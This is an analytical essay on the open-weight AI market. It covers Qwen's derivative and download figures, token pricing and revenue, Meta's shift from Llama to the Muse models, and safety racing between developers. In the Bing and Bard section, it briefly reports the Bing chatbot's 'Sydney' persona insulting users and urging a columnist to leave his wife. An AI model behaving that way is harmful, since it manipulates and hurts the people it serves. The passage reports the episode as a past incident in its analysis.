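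The derivative figures are easier to explain. Hugging Face reports 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day during 2026, and at that rate 113,000 would grow to 151,448 in a little over six months. The March report probably used a count from a few weeks earlier. The figure of 200,000 includes models that mention Qwen in a tag but may not descend from it. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, gives Alibaba's 300,000 alongside the count for "Hugging Face alone", which suggests that Alibaba adds derivatives from elsewhere, most likely its own ModelScope. Nobody outside Alibaba has published a check of that total, so 151,448 is the safer number. It is 2.6 times the count for all of Meta's models and 4.7 times the count for Llama, which implies roughly 58,000 and 32,000. Google's models have 82,506.

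Estimates of China's share of downloads vary just as much. It is 17% in Longpre and colleagues' data for the year to August 2025, 41% in Hugging Face's report of March 2026, and 56% of cumulative downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Longpre and colleagues include image and speech models and credit each download to whoever uploaded the file, so downloads of a Qwen model repackaged by an American don't count toward China's share. Lambert and Brand count only mainline language models from known developers, where Chinese firms are strongest. All three put China ahead of the United States, but the size of the lead depends on which models each source counts and how it credits downloads.

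### From three American firms to a scattered market, and back

Longpre and colleagues go back to June 2020, far enough to cover an earlier generation of open models. They cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, and use a standard measure of concentration in a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. It adds up the squares of the market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl index (H) measures how concentrated downloads are by adding up the squares of each developer's share. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, H is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With ten equal developers it is 0.10, and with only one developer it is 1.

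Downloads were most concentrated at the start. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of them, mostly for models that sort text or match pictures to captions, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's CLIP. Stable Diffusion then made image generation popular, and thousands of volunteers published their own styles and adaptations of it. The share of downloads held by developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half, while the three American firms' share became marginal.

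Concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads of recent models in the year to August. Longpre and colleagues see a cycle in which a new kind of model disperses the market, which then concentrates around whoever leads the next kind. Two rounds are not much evidence for a cycle. But Google, Meta and OpenAI had the largest position anyone has held in open models, and it did not protect them when demand shifted to other models.

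The same data show that publishers also compete for users with groups that repackage their models. The largest uploader of new models that year was lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models to run easily on personal computers. It had 16.4% of downloads, against 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen under their own names. Together with two similar groups, it had more than 22%. People who get a model this way don't deal with the firm that trained it, and next time they may take whatever model the repackager recommends.

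### Whether adoption brings money

Paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold during 2026, but spending rose only 7.6-fold and had almost stopped growing by the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the price elasticity of demand, which compares the percentage rise in use with the percentage fall in price, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. As prices fall, total spending grows if elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Over the last four weeks of that period, token use rose 39% and spending did not rise.

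Flat spending puts the elasticity near 1. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes it as falling "ever closer to zero", but at zero, cheaper tokens would bring no extra use. As in the earlier example of the cloud firm, cheap models can still be profitable for their publisher when total spending is flat, provided spending shifts towards that publisher.

Business spending outside OpenRouter has slowed in the same way. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses and tracks their AI spending, found that token spending grew 42% in July 2026 but only 1.5% across August and September, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). In October, spending rose 1.65% while the average price fell 21%. These figures cover only four months, and Ramp's co-chief executive has acknowledged that the plateau might be temporary.

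Closed models still take most of the money, including about three-quarters of spending on two marketplaces with different customers. Peter Walker, who runs OpenRouter's data analysis, says in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that open-weight models carry about 60% of the tokens on the service but bring in only 26% of the spending. The average closed token there costs a little over four times as much as the average open one. The gap is wider on Vercel, which runs a similar service for software developers. Open-weight models went from 7% of its tokens at the end of 2025 to more than 71% in September 2026, but accounted for only about 23% of estimated spending, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. On 30 November, OpenRouter's customers spent the most on Google's models, which passed Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take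 First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

In late September 2026 OpenRouter handled 164 trillion tokens a week at an average of $0.14 per million, or about $23 million a week. Open-weight models' 26% share comes to roughly $6 million. Anthropic, a closed developer, averaged over $600 million a week in revenue in the first half of the year. Most use of open models happens elsewhere, on companies' own machines or directly through cloud providers, so this comparison greatly understates their value. But even fifty times $6 million would be only about half of Anthropic's weekly revenue.

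The publisher receives only part of the $6 million, because anyone may host the model. OnlyCFO reports that American companies serve 44% of the tokens that customers buy from Chinese-built models on OpenRouter. The models' developers, who also sell access, and other hosts serve the rest. Interconnects notes that Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese open-weight model. Cursor collects the payments from customers who use its program.

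Alibaba is the most important test case because it has both the widest adoption and a cloud business that can profit from it. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba as using open release to build an ecosystem and infrastructure, with models of every size and frequent updates. Alibaba's cloud revenue cannot confirm that this strategy works, because it combines spending by customers who came for Qwen's open models, others who pay for its closed models, and many who would have rented servers anyway. The number of paying cloud customers who first used Qwen's free weights could settle the question, but Alibaba has not published it. Download data give some reason to doubt the strategy, because Qwen is strongest in tiny models, which need cloud servers least.

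OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and the larger version became one of the most successful open releases of its size. If wide use of a free model brought in paying customers, the share of businesses that pay OpenAI might have risen over the next year. In Ramp's data, that share was 40.6% in October 2026, the same as a year earlier. The share paying Anthropic, which keeps Claude closed, rose from 16.6% to 44.8%. OpenAI might have lost customers without gpt-oss, and Ramp's clients are not a random sample of companies. Still, the two firms' results give no sign that publishing weights raised sales much or that withholding them reduced sales.

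Open release may still bring gains that don't appear as model revenue, such as Nvidia's chip sales. The revenue data concern the narrower claim that people who adopt a firm's open model become its customers, and so far the evidence for that claim is thin.

### How long a lead lasts

Most leads in open models have been short. The table uses shares of new activity because running totals are slow to reflect a change of leader. Llama stayed ahead in total downloads until September 2025, well after developers had begun basing new projects on Qwen.

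| Developer and measure | High point | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, new derivatives | 57%, December 2023 | All European developers had 4% by February 2026 |
| Meta, new derivatives | 44%, August 2024 | 11% by February 2026 |
| Meta, open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 37%, January 2025 | No model in the top ten by August 2025 |
| DeepSeek, open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 76%, June 2025 | 31% by January 2026 |
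| Alibaba, new derivatives | 69%, February 2026 | 180 to 210 new ones a day through July 2026 |

Leads in token use end fastest. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter by January, though it was far less prominent in download counts. The investor Tomasz Tunguz lists MiniMax and Kimi as the leaders after DeepSeek's early run, followed by models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek led again by November 2026. In the last week of that month, one DeepSeek model handled 100 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and was in first place for the sixth week, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026). The week before, a second DeepSeek model was in second place for the fifth week running, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Tencent's Hy4 then overtook that second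 model.

Users of closed models leave quickly too. Tunguz (2025), using OpenRouter's data, found that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40% to 50%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek's open R1 kept 25% to 35%. Leads are therefore short in this market, at least among customers who can switch models by changing one line of a program, and open release does not prevent this.

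The best evidence of persistence comes from Llama and Google's Gemma. Lambert and Brand found that each family kept about 10% of new derivatives over the year to March 2026, although their owners released few new models, and no other developer except Alibaba came close. Llama was also still the most downloaded Western family at the end of 2025, when, according to Lambert, Meta was neither updating nor supporting it. In May 2026 the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, by then almost two years old, had 152.4 million total downloads, more than any other model of its size. The nearest Qwen model had 133.8 million.

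Automated systems may account for most downloads of an old model. New derivatives are stronger evidence of continued interest, because somebody had to choose Llama as a starting point when better models were free. Some developers were probably continuing earlier projects, reusing code and training examples they had already fitted to Llama, and others may have distrusted Chinese models or followed old tutorials. Llama kept about a quarter of its peak share a year and a half later, which is roughly what remains of an open-model lead when the publisher stops competing for it. That is an advantage over a newcomer, but Meta earned nothing directly from those users because it didn't charge them.

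American models have also done far better than their total downloads suggest. Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size at the same age, using what they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = D / C

A model's score is its downloads a given number of days after release divided by the downloads of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same point. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after seven days and the tenth-placed model in its class had 24,000, so Qwen3.5-4B scored about 7.

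By this measure, gpt-oss kept its early popularity unusually well. The larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion weights, scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 19 after two weeks and was still at 11 after two months. The Qwen3.5 model of similar size scored about 7. Z.ai's GLM-5, in the largest size class, reached 20 after a month but fell to 7 by the third.

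The scores somewhat overstate the success of recent large models. Total downloads of open models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a model released in 2025 or 2026 reached a much bigger audience in its first weeks than the older models used as the benchmark. There are also few models with 100 billion to 250 billion weights, and several of the top ten in that class are Mistral models from 2024. The scores can be a poor guide to use as well. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 throughout the months that Lambert and Brand tracked it, while DeepSeek's models together were still among the most used on OpenRouter, presumably because few people can run a model that large themselves.

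The success of gpt-oss is also evidence against the idea that early leaders are hard to displace. OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model for years, but within about six months its two models had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's models combined. If Qwen's or Llama's existing users had been a serious barrier, a newcomer should have found this harder. OpenAI succeeded with a well-known name and a good model of a convenient size.

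Qwen's lead is the longest so far among developers of open language models. It had at least 40% of new derivatives from May 2025, and Hugging Face's count of Qwen derivatives was still rising quickly in July 2026, so the lead had lasted at least fourteen months. Mistral and Meta each led for less than a year before a better model family arrived. Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, but Alibaba has kept releasing new ones, with Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Nobody can yet tell how much of Qwen's position would survive a long gap between releases, because Alibaba has not left one.

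## Meta's record from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta argued for open release more fully than any other large firm, but it withheld the weights of its best model in April 2026 and began publishing weights again four months later. If Llama's wide use had given Meta a lasting advantage, Meta should have been slow to give it up. These two reversals are therefore a hard test of the claim that open release builds such an advantage.

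### The reasons Zuckerberg gave

Mark Zuckerberg first made the commercial case for open release to investors, on an earnings call in April 2023. He said that Meta, unlike some of its competitors, did not sell cloud computing and so had little reason to keep its AI software private. He argued that Meta would benefit if the industry standardised on the tools Meta already used, because it could then adopt other people's improvements. On a call in February 2024 he added that outside developers make open models cheaper to run and safer, and that publishing models helps Meta to recruit. He thought Meta gave up little by publishing them, because other open models would exist anyway and a model needs a lot more work before it becomes a product.

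In July 2024 he made the case to the public in an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, which accompanied Llama 3.1. He gave four reasons why publishing Llama was good for Meta:

- Meta needed the best models without depending on a competitor for them. Zuckerberg complained about building apps under Apple's rules, and argued that a Llama used only by Meta would never attract the tools and chips that keep a technology competitive.
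- Competition was so close that publishing any one model gave away little.
- Selling access to models was not Meta's business, so free release did not reduce its revenue.
- Openness had paid before. Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing the designs of its servers and data centres, because suppliers then built to those designs.

The server example is weaker than it looks, because a supplier that builds to Meta's design can sell Meta cheaper servers, while a company that fine-tunes Llama usually sells Meta nothing.

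The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports a simpler explanation from sceptics, that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to upset its rivals by giving away a powerful model. Zuckerberg, however, predicted in the letter that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, according to Dataconomy. He had also told a podcast in 2024 that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed so much that openness became irresponsible.

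### From a leaked research model to Llama 4

| Date | Model | Terms | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Researchers only | Behind OpenAI's best |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open weights, most commercial use allowed | Behind GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights, outputs may train other models | Close to the best closed models |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights, Llama licence | Disappointing |
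| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Fourth on one leading index |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Small model for personal computers |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Among the best, by Meta's account |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, restrictive licence | Behind three Chinese open models at coding |

About a week after Meta released the first LLaMA to researchers, somebody posted a link to the weights on the web forum 4chan, and anyone could then download them. The leak made the restriction pointless for that model. Llama 2's quality explains better than the leak why Meta licensed it to businesses five months later. GPT-4 was clearly stronger, so Meta could not have charged much for access to Llama 2.

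Llama 3.1 fits this pattern less well, because Meta published a 405-billion-parameter version that it considered as good as the best closed models. The release is still consistent with Habibi's estimate that a five-point lead over the best open model would lower the chance of release by only about five percentage points. Meta also had no paid API in 2024, so it had few sales to lose.

Llama 4 damaged Meta's standing with developers. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed Behemoth, a more powerful model meant to act as a teacher for the others, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted it had raised its benchmark scores by using specialised versions it had not released. The downloadable version did less well. In a post that Fortune quotes, a Meta executive denied the more serious charge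 that the company had trained on the test questions.

In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that Llama would become the industry standard by staying competitive in every generation. Within a year, Llama 4 was no longer competitive, and developers who wanted an open model increasingly started from Qwen instead. Meta reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence". It suggested that Meta would keep some of its most advanced models closed, as Bellan (2025) pointed out in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*.

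### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. At first, only selected customers could use the model outside Meta's own products, through an API.

The Decoder linked the decision to Meta's need to start earning back its enormous spending on data centres and researchers. However, a closed model without a public API brings in no fees, and Meta did not charge for access until July, when it launched the Meta Model API alongside Muse Spark 1.1. The need for revenue therefore explains the April decision only if Meta already intended to sell access, as the private preview suggests it did.

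Model quality fits the timing well, although the usual prediction, that a firm closes its models when it leads, is slightly wrong here because Meta was still trailing. Muse Spark was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score from several tests, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Habibi measured a model's lead over the best *open* model, and the three models ahead of Muse Spark were most likely closed ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, Muse Spark was better than any model customers could download, and publishing it would have given that lead away.

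Safety is a weaker explanation, although Zuckerberg had raised it in 2025. Meta published a later version of the same model in October after extra safety training, and it could presumably have done similar training in April. Safety may have delayed an open release but did not rule one out.

Politics would have pushed Meta to keep publishing its models. Zuckerberg argued in his 2024 letter that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights, and would only weaken the United States and its allies. By the time Meta closed Muse Spark, Chinese developers had made the best open models for more than a year, so by his reasoning it was a bad time to stop.

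Closing the model also upset developers who had built projects on Llama. The software engineer Addy Osmani, writing after the API launch, praised Meta's low prices but reported that many people felt the closure as a loss. Meta seems to have expected this reaction. Wang said on the day of the first release that the company planned to open future versions, and Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta most likely closed the model because it finally had one worth selling.

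### Why Meta opened models again

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model distilled from Muse Spark (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), the model would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's engineers reduced this to under 20, so it can run on a personal computer with one ordinary graphics card. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier.

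Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that people will be safest if many of them have their own highly capable AI agents, so that no company, government or AI system can dominate the rest. Open models, he says, help spread that power. He explains the change of course briefly, saying that Meta's new AI group was up and running, so it would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He had not limited the commitment to "some" models when he presented Llama as a future industry standard.

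Meta's lead over open models disappeared between April and August. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Muse Spark 1.1 tied with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By then, a customer could download a model about as good as the one Meta was selling. Habibi's pattern predicts that Meta would become more willing to publish at that point, and it did within weeks.

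In the essay, Zuckerberg also asks Washington to loosen restrictions on training data, which he says give foreign developers an advantage, and to avoid rules that would delay American releases even by a month. He opposes restricting access to foreign open models and defends distillation, arguing that people may learn from anything they can observe. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation. The freedom to distil other companies' models is most valuable to a firm that trails them, as Meta did. Meta did not need that freedom for Glimmer, which it distilled from its own model.

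Releasing a model on the same day as the essay made these requests more persuasive, so politics probably affected the timing. Politics is less convincing as the main cause, because Chinese competition was as strong an argument for openness in April, when Meta closed Muse Spark, as in August, when it reversed the decision.

Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, argues that Meta was mainly trying to reach hardware it does not control. Glimmer puts Meta's technology on personal computers, where Meta has no operating system. This is plausible, but people can run Glimmer without using Facebook or any other Meta product, so Meta still has to find a way to earn revenue from being there. Nolan instead emphasises Meta's need to regain momentum and reassure investors. Publishing a small distilled model was an inexpensive way to attempt both, especially as Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence is much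 looser than Llama's was.

### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta had promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and released them on 15 October, more than nine weeks later. It had already replaced the model by then, so it gave up very little by releasing the weights. Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September at the same price as 1.2, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), so few paying customers had a reason to stay with the older model. A few days before the open release, Meta also launched Muse Wonder, its strongest model to date, through the API and its coding tool, Muse Code.

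The published version, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion for each token. It was strong by American standards and uneven by Chinese ones. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, gives these results from Meta's own comparison:

- On JobBench, a test of AI agents, it scored 61.8. Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, scored 31.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2.
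- On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, it scored 76.4, behind Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 85 and also behind GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8.
- On MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose the right software tools for a task, it scored 89.2 and beat every other model Meta listed.

Developers choosing an open model for coding therefore had three better Chinese options on the day Muse Spark Open came out. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names coding as one of two uses for the model. The results where the model came first also call for caution, because Meta chose the tests.

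The Muse Spark Open licence lets developers adapt the model and build it into their own software without a fee, as long as they display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and avoid military and critical infrastructure uses. But a company that sells the model as a hosted service and has taken more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Meta. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg presented the many companies hosting Llama as an advantage, and the Llama licence let nearly all of them host it. In 2026 those companies compete with Meta's own API, which Meta wanted the new licence to protect. Amazon put a similar condition on Ergo in December.

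When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it had not said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). By 21 October it wanted to keep them private, and Wang cited security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta had some evidence for the security concern, because it could not rule out that Wonder without its safeguards would reach Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so this finding is a much better safety reason than any Meta gave for closing Muse Spark.

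Even without the finding, Meta would have had a commercial reason to keep Wonder closed, because it was the best model Meta had to sell. It will be easier to judge whether safety or sales mattered more once a stronger model replaces Wonder. If Meta then publishes Wonder's weights without a new way to prevent misuse, sales were probably the main reason. If Meta keeps the weights private after they have lost most of their commercial value, safety becomes a much more convincing explanation.

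### Which of the 2024 reasons survived

| Reason in 2023 and 2024 | What Meta did in 2026 | Whether the reason still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders improve the model and make it cheaper to run | Published a small model and one it had already replaced | In part |
| The industry standardises on Meta's tools | Replaced Llama with a new family under new licences | Hardly for models, though PyTorch remains a standard |
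| Meta must not depend on a rival's platform | Built its own closed models | Yes, but it no longer requires open release |
| Publishing one model gives away little | Kept Muse Spark 1.2 to itself for ten weeks and Muse Wonder for longer | No |
| Meta does not sell access to models | Opened a paid API and launched Muse Code | No |

Zuckerberg's view of how quickly competitors catch up hardly changed between his letter and his essay. In 2024 he thought that Meta gave up little advantage by publishing a model, because competitors were so close. In the essay he writes that others copy innovations within months, and concludes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Both conclusions can be right, because a two-month lead is worth much more to a company that charges other businesses for its models than to one that gives them away inside free apps. Meta began charging other businesses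 in July 2026. Zuckerberg also plans to auction computing power to people who want more than the free service offers, which would make Meta's revenue depend even more on having a better model than its rivals.

Meta's desire for independence remains because it was always mainly a reason to build models rather than to release them. Meta can run a closed model in WhatsApp without asking Google or OpenAI for permission. In 2024 Zuckerberg added that Llama would fall behind unless outsiders built tools and chips for it, but by 2026 outsiders were building such tools for open models in general. Muse Spark Open supported vLLM, llama.cpp and other common programs on the day it was released. Meta could rely on that shared software even if nobody used its weights.

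In the passage most awkward for Meta, Zuckerberg warns against leading developers that train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He means models that nobody else can use at all, so selling access to Wonder does not strictly contradict him. Still, a company that uses Wonder through an API depends on Meta much as Meta once feared depending on others.

### What Llama brought Meta

Meta earned some revenue from Llama but has never published how much. In July 2023 Zuckerberg told investors that he wanted a share of the revenue when large cloud companies resold Llama, but did not expect it to be large in the near term. According to a filing in a copyright suit that authors brought against Meta, made public in March 2025, Meta received a percentage of the revenue of companies hosting its models. Neither source gives an amount. Zuckerberg's claim that selling access was not Meta's business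 was therefore fair as a description of its scale, but not strictly accurate. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, concludes that Llama brought Meta influence while its rivals captured more of the revenue.

Better models may also have increased advertising revenue, where Meta expected most of the benefit. But Meta would have had that gain from a closed Llama too. Publishing Llama added only the gain that came from outsiders' work, which Meta has not publicly estimated.

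Meta's record offers little evidence that open releases help with hiring. Some of the original LLaMA researchers left to found Mistral, and in 2025, after more than two years of open releases, Meta still had to offer very large pay packages to attract the people it wanted. Its rivals were also paying heavily, so openness may have made recruitment easier, but not by enough to spare Meta the expense.

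In a 2024 podcast, Zuckerberg suggested that Meta, which expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, would save billions if outsiders found ways to run models 10% more efficiently. Outsiders did make models cheaper to run, through programs such as llama.cpp and vLLM, and Meta can use that work for free, as can Google and Alibaba. Meta has not said how much it saved, or how much of the work would have happened anyway around Mistral's or Qwen's models.

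Some of what Meta learned from Llama's users may also have lost its value when the company started over. Meta called Muse Spark a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work, and its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes the preceding 14 months as a move from rebuilding its foundations to competing with the best. General lessons about training and safety would carry over to Muse, but the adjustments outsiders made to Llama's weights would not.

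Developers who built on Llama now know that Meta can stop publishing a model family after three years. Meta has made no commitment for Muse comparable to its handover of PyTorch. It has given its independent directors the power to approve its safety rules for releases, but it alone decides whether to release another open version of Muse.

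## How competition presses on safety practices

If a two-month lead is as valuable as Zuckerberg says, a developer that sells access to its models could lose a lot by spending two extra months on safety testing. It therefore has a reason to test less, release sooner or weaken its safeguards to keep a rival from getting ahead. It is harder to establish how often firms act on that reason, because they also publish documents late and rewrite their rules for reasons unrelated to competition, and some of them stopped work on their best models in 2026.

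### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of the problem, which later papers have extended. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

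c − s.

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. The value e measures how much a team dislikes losing. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

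Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The rival therefore cuts its precautions when

s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e.

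The highest level of safety the leader can sustain is D/e, where D is its lead, because if it were any more careful the rival would gain by overtaking it with lower standards. A leader whose lead is at least e can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit, but write the lead as Δ.

When e, which measures how much a team dislikes losing, is 0.8, a leader can set its safety as high as 0.5 with a lead of 0.4, but only as high as 0.125 with a lead of 0.1. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 87.5% as the race gets closer. With the larger lead, the rival would have to lower its safety to 0.1 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.1. Conceding has the same expected payoff (0.5 × 0.2), so the rival gains nothing by taking the risk. Because the limit on safety depends on how much the rival dislikes losing, a leader that wants to be more careful loses the race if it tries.

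Knowing more about competitors also makes the race more dangerous. If e is 0.8 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 75% |
| Only their own | 63% | 80% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 79% |

A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. The leader's advantage tends to shrink as more teams compete, averaging a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

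The model assumes one finish line and one winner, but several developers sell foundation models at the same time, and a firm that falls behind in spring may lead by autumn. Losing one round is therefore much less damaging than losing the race in the model, which is like having a lower e. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that teams cannot make agreements.

### Reasons to expect more caution

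Safety may help a firm sell its models and hire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice soon afterwards. He reports similar but less consistent effects with customers and the press.

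Accidents can also hurt the firm responsible, which gives it a reason to be careful even if nobody rewards caution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that *Racing to the Precipice* ignores this by giving every team the same payoff of 0 after a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes nearly the opposite. In its model, careful teams give up some payoff and move more slowly, while careless teams bear the risk they create themselves.

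Leading developers can also agree to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging, all of which would reduce enmity between teams. A binding agreement could let the teams choose more safety than any of them would choose alone.

Small changes to the model show how much each of these might matter. If precautions reduce speed by only half as much, the leader's limit on safety doubles. It also doubles if the rival dislikes losing half as much. If the firm that causes a disaster loses an additional L, the limit becomes (D(1 + L) + L)/(e + L). The table gives the leader's limit in each case, starting from e = 0.8. Only the original case and the change in e come from the paper's formula.

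| Change to the model | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Precautions cost half as much speed | 0.25 | 1 |
| The rival dislikes losing half as much | 0.25 | 1 |
| The firm that causes a disaster loses an extra 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

In a close race, making accidents expensive for the firm responsible helps most, at least with these numbers. This depends on people noticing the accident and knowing whose model caused it. Public embarrassment over a chatbot falls mainly on its maker, but a pathogen designed with a model's help would harm everyone, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough.

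Commercial rewards for safety have a similar weakness, since customers notice a data leak much sooner than a missing test for biological weapons. Researchers looking for a job know more about safety practices, so competition for recruits may reward safety better than competition for customers. But Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever it is known for, which gives its rivals a false picture of what recruits value. Amodei admits that a race to the top works best when the careful company is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Rivals then copy the leader's pace as well as its safety practices.

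Theorists disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors race however large the shared disaster might be, because the advantage of coming first destroys the value of waiting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the reward for being first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work, may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The size of the disaster gives a firm no reason to wait if it expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system anyway, but a strong reason if it expects the rival to wait too.

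### Bing and Bard in 2023

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In long conversations it sometimes took on a persona called Sydney, which insulted users and told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Within two weeks, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, and it later relaxed the limit.

Satya Nadella said at the time that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance, so competition influenced the launch. Inexperience also contributed, because few companies had run such a chatbot for the public and Microsoft's testers had apparently not held enough very long conversations. But the fix took only days, which suggests that a somewhat longer trial would have shown it was needed.

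Google is a better test because it had already developed a comparable chatbot but largely kept it from the public, citing the risk to its reputation if the system gave wrong answers. It had shown the underlying language model, LaMDA, in 2021. After ChatGPT's success, Google announced Bard, which was built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

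That April, The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The manager who received their assessment denied playing down the risks and said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further concerns. Google described Bard as an early experiment and limited how many people could use it.

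Competition is the most likely explanation for Google's change, since the main new development was a rival's popular product. Google may also have concluded from ChatGPT that people would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, which would have been a sound reason to reconsider the risk. Google lost a lot of market value over one error but went ahead with the launch.

### Shorter tests and late documents

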